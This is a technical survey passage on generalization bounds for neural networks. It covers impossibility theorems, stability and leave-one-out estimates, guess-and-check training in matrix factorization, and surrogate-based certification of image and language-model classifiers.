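Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, if the class is rich compared with the sample, no formula based on the trained network and its training set can give a value close to the true error in every case. Their argument resembles Bartlett and Long's comparison of two situations, but here the formula can use the whole training set, including the training loss.

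Let the class have VC dimension $d_{\rm VC}$, and let $n\le d_{\rm VC}/2$:

1. Take $d_{\rm VC}$ points that the class can label in every way, and make the inputs uniform over them. Choose the true labelling at random and draw $n$ examples.
2. Suppose that one algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and returns it whenever it fits the sample. Its error is zero.
3. A second algorithm returns a random labelling that fits the sample. It gets about half of the unseen points wrong, so its error is at least about $(d_{\rm VC}-n)/(2d_{\rm VC})$, which is at least 1/4.
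4. Given the sample, every labelling that fits it is equally likely to be the true one. The sample and the returned function therefore have the same joint distribution under both algorithms, and no formula that uses only these two can distinguish them.

Any estimate will differ from the true error by about 1/8 or more for at least one of the two algorithms in roughly half of the cases. An upper bound that is valid for the second algorithm must be far too high for the first.

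Gastpar and colleagues argue that this limitation covers bounds based on spectral norms, Frobenius norms, path norms and distance from initialisation, as well as VC bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior and many measures of sharpness. They acknowledge that others may disagree about which published bounds fall within the theorem. For example, suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere, a halfspace determines their labels, and the algorithm returns that halfspace. The classifier is perfect, but some inputs lie very close to its boundary, so the margin is tiny and the margin bound is large.

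The theorem does not show that a given bound is loose for a given network. It is compatible with Lei and Xie's non-vacuous bound, for example, because a norm bound can be small for networks with small norms and loose for others that also generalise.

### Assumptions that allow a close bound

One way to avoid this problem is to restrict the data distribution to exclude the random labellings used in the proof, which have no pattern. For example, Shamir's theorem for linear classifiers assumes that some direction separates the whole distribution with margin $\gamma$.

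The other way is to use knowledge of the training algorithm, but this knowledge is not always enough. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain families of functions well, we cannot always estimate its error from the training sample. Their main example has $q$ labels and functions that add up multiples of the input coordinates modulo $q$. Any two of these functions disagree on a fraction $1-1/q$ of the inputs, so a returned function is either correct everywhere or wrong on that fraction of the inputs.

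Suppose the algorithm prefers a small family of these functions and returns a member whenever one fits. If the true function is in the family, the algorithm usually finds it. But a member often also fits a sample from a function outside the family, and the algorithm then returns the wrong function. With 11 labels, every estimator's estimate of the error is off by about 0.45 with probability above 0.4, even if the estimator has a complete description of the algorithm. Guessing at random between the two possible errors would do almost as well. Neural networks can represent functions of this kind for $q=2$, and some special architectures can learn them by gradient descent, but the example is far from ordinary image classification.

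*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that if training is stable, meaning that removing one example rarely changes the predictions, then leaving each example out in turn and testing on it accurately estimates the error. The norm can matter here through the training method. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies the stability of networks that fit the data with the smallest possible norm. If the networks' stability parameter, which limits how much one example can affect the loss, falls like $n^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>0$, the generalisation gap tends to zero.

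Feldman and colleagues also study a classifier that memorises. It stores the correct labels for the training inputs that a base classifier gets wrong, so its training error is always zero and gives no information about the true error. The true error is the probability that a new input is not in the training set and the base classifier gets it wrong. They estimate it by the fraction of the $n$ training examples that occur exactly once and that the base classifier gets wrong. When the base classifier comes from a class of VC dimension $d_{\rm VC}$, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most of order $d_{\rm VC}\ln(n/d_{\rm VC})/n$.

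This bound contains no norm, and the memorised part can be as complicated as the data require. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks have a similar form, with a simple boundary and many small fluctuations around the training points. But a trained network does not come divided into these two parts, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

### Drawing weights at random until they fit

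One way to test whether the optimiser matters is to replace it with "guess and check", which redraws all the weights at random until they fit the training data. If the resulting network generalises as well as one trained by gradient descent, then most weight settings that fit the data must generalise well, and gradient descent contributes little. This claim is called the volume hypothesis, and experiments on it have conflicted. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check matched gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in that comparison and found that guess and check generalised worse, especially in wide networks.

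Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, settled the question for a simpler model, matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix $W^*$ from $n$ measurements $\langle A_i,W^*\rangle$, each a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries. The network is

$$W=W_L\,\phi\big(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1))\big),$$

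where the activation $\phi$ acts on each entry. The test loss is the mean squared error on measurements orthogonal to all those in the training set.

For large width, guess and check fails. The activation must satisfy $\phi(-u)=-\phi(u)$, as the identity and the hyperbolic tangent do, and the weights are independent with variance proportional to one over the number of inputs to their layer. With Gaussian weights, which have no upper limit, the theorem gives for any fixed $\varepsilon,\varepsilon'>0$

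$$\Pr(\text{test loss}<\varepsilon\mid\text{training loss}<\varepsilon')-\Pr(\text{test loss}<\varepsilon)=O\big(1/\sqrt m\big).$$

In the limit of large width $m$, fitting the training data therefore does not help predict new measurements. The entries of $W$ become independent Gaussian variables, and its values on orthogonal measurements are also independent, so the training measurements contain no information about the others. Smaller random weights would not solve this, because they only bring the predictions on new measurements closer to zero.

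Gradient descent can succeed where guess and check fails. An earlier theorem shows that, for two layers without activations, gradient descent from very small initial weights approximately recovers $W^*$ at any width if the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices.

Depth has the opposite effect. Suppose $W^*$ has rank one and Frobenius norm 1, the network has no activations, and the random weights are rescaled so that their product also has norm 1. If the measurements roughly preserve the size of matrices of rank at most two, guess and check achieves a test loss below a constant times the training threshold, except with probability of order $1/L$. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, because its largest singular value is much larger than the others. Almost any such product that fits the measurements must then be close to $W^*$.

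This second theorem constrains the norm of the product rather than of each layer. The first theorem constrains no norm, but it excludes the ReLU and fixes the training threshold before the width grows, so a threshold that shrinks with the width might give a different result. In experiments with $5\times5$ rank-one matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check did no better than a single random draw when the networks were made wider, but came closer to gradient descent when they were made deeper.

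In the wide network, the class and the training loss are not enough to predict generalisation, so the explanation must include the training method. In the deep network, the architecture and the distribution of the weights are enough. Neither result rules out a role for norms in trained networks. In a network without activations, a matrix of low rank can be represented with smaller weights than one of higher rank with the same Frobenius norm. For two layers whose product $W$ has Frobenius norm 1, the smallest sum of squared weights is 2 if $W$ has rank one, but about 4.5 if it has five equal nonzero singular values. Gradient descent may therefore find a good solution that also has a small norm.

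### Certifying a network through a simpler one

Some current bounds avoid the weights of the trained network altogether. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, start from the fact that a network $f$ can be wrong only where a second network $h$ is wrong or where the two disagree. In terms of error rates,

$$F(f)\le F(h)+\Pr\big(f(x)\ne h(x)\big).$$

The surrogate $h$ is a predictor with a good bound. Estimating the disagreement between $f$ and $h$ requires new inputs but no labels. The argument does not limit the norm of $f$ or how it was trained.

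They certified a convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet18, a residual network, on CIFAR10. After setting aside validation data, they kept 20% of the remaining training images (about 10,800 on MNIST and 9,000 on CIFAR10) to measure disagreement. All bounds hold with probability 0.99.

| Upper bound on the error rate of the original network | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | $3\times10^8$% | $4\times10^{21}$% |
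| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Randomised surrogate (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Measured test error, for comparison | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Bazinet and colleagues attribute the enormous values of the norm bound to the cross-entropy loss, which increases the weight norms. The comparison used a norm bound for sparse networks, such as convolutional ones.

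The compressed surrogates use a method that Lotfi and colleagues developed for large language models. The method freezes a pretrained network, trains a small correction to it, and stores the correction in as few bits as possible. The bound works like the earlier one for weights stored in finitely many bits, except that it depends on the length of the compressed code instead of the length of the full list of weights, so a shorter code gives a tighter bound.

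The language models, DistilBERT and GPT2, classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. About 500,000 labelled reviews and 2.8 million unlabelled ones were available. The surrogates' corrections took up about 2 kilobytes. The loss was a Huber loss, a smooth penalty on wrong probabilities, which here could not exceed 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. For GPT2, the bound was 0.152, not far below the maximum, and the test loss was 0.010.

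These bounds apply to the average classification loss on new reviews from the same source, not to the quality or truth of generated text. Bazinet and colleagues leave an extension to text generation for future work. They also tried storing the full language models at lower precision, but the models were still too large for a non-vacuous compression bound. At 4 bits per weight, however, some of them provably disagreed with the originals on only about 2% of reviews.

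### From a certificate to an explanation

The bound leaves out much of the information in the compressed surrogates. On CIFAR10, the surrogate's base network was first trained on half of the training set. The correction learned from the other half took up only about 30 bytes and improved the network little, if at all. The bound counts only those 30 bytes, because the base network was fixed before the second half of the data was used. The bound therefore resembles a test on held-out images and does not explain how the base network learned to classify images.

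The best surrogate bound similarly comes from training on a random subset of the images and testing on the rest, with no complexity penalty. If the 9,000 CIFAR10 images used to measure disagreement had kept their labels, testing the original network on them would have given an upper bound of about 6.4%, far below 17.4%. The surrogate method is therefore useful mainly when labels are scarce. Gastpar and colleagues likewise regard numerically tight information-theoretic bounds as about as useful as a validation set.

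A surrogate bound also cannot identify a property of the original weights. If two networks make identical predictions but one has a norm a thousand times larger, both disagree equally often with the surrogate and get the same bound. The surrogate's short code describes a different set of weights, and the bound does not explain why gradient descent on the original network should end up close to the surrogate.

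An accurate surrogate with a short code is still evidence about the task. There are only $2^{240}$ codes of 30 bytes, far too few to fit random labels on thousands of images, so such a surrogate shows that the labels follow a pattern that the base network already represents well. Learning theory alone does not predict that one exists. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that any function belongs to some small class. A small class guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but not that any of its members fits the data. The paper regards it as an open question whether such guarantees apply to practical networks. It counts compression bounds among the evidence that they do, and the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues among the evidence that they don't.
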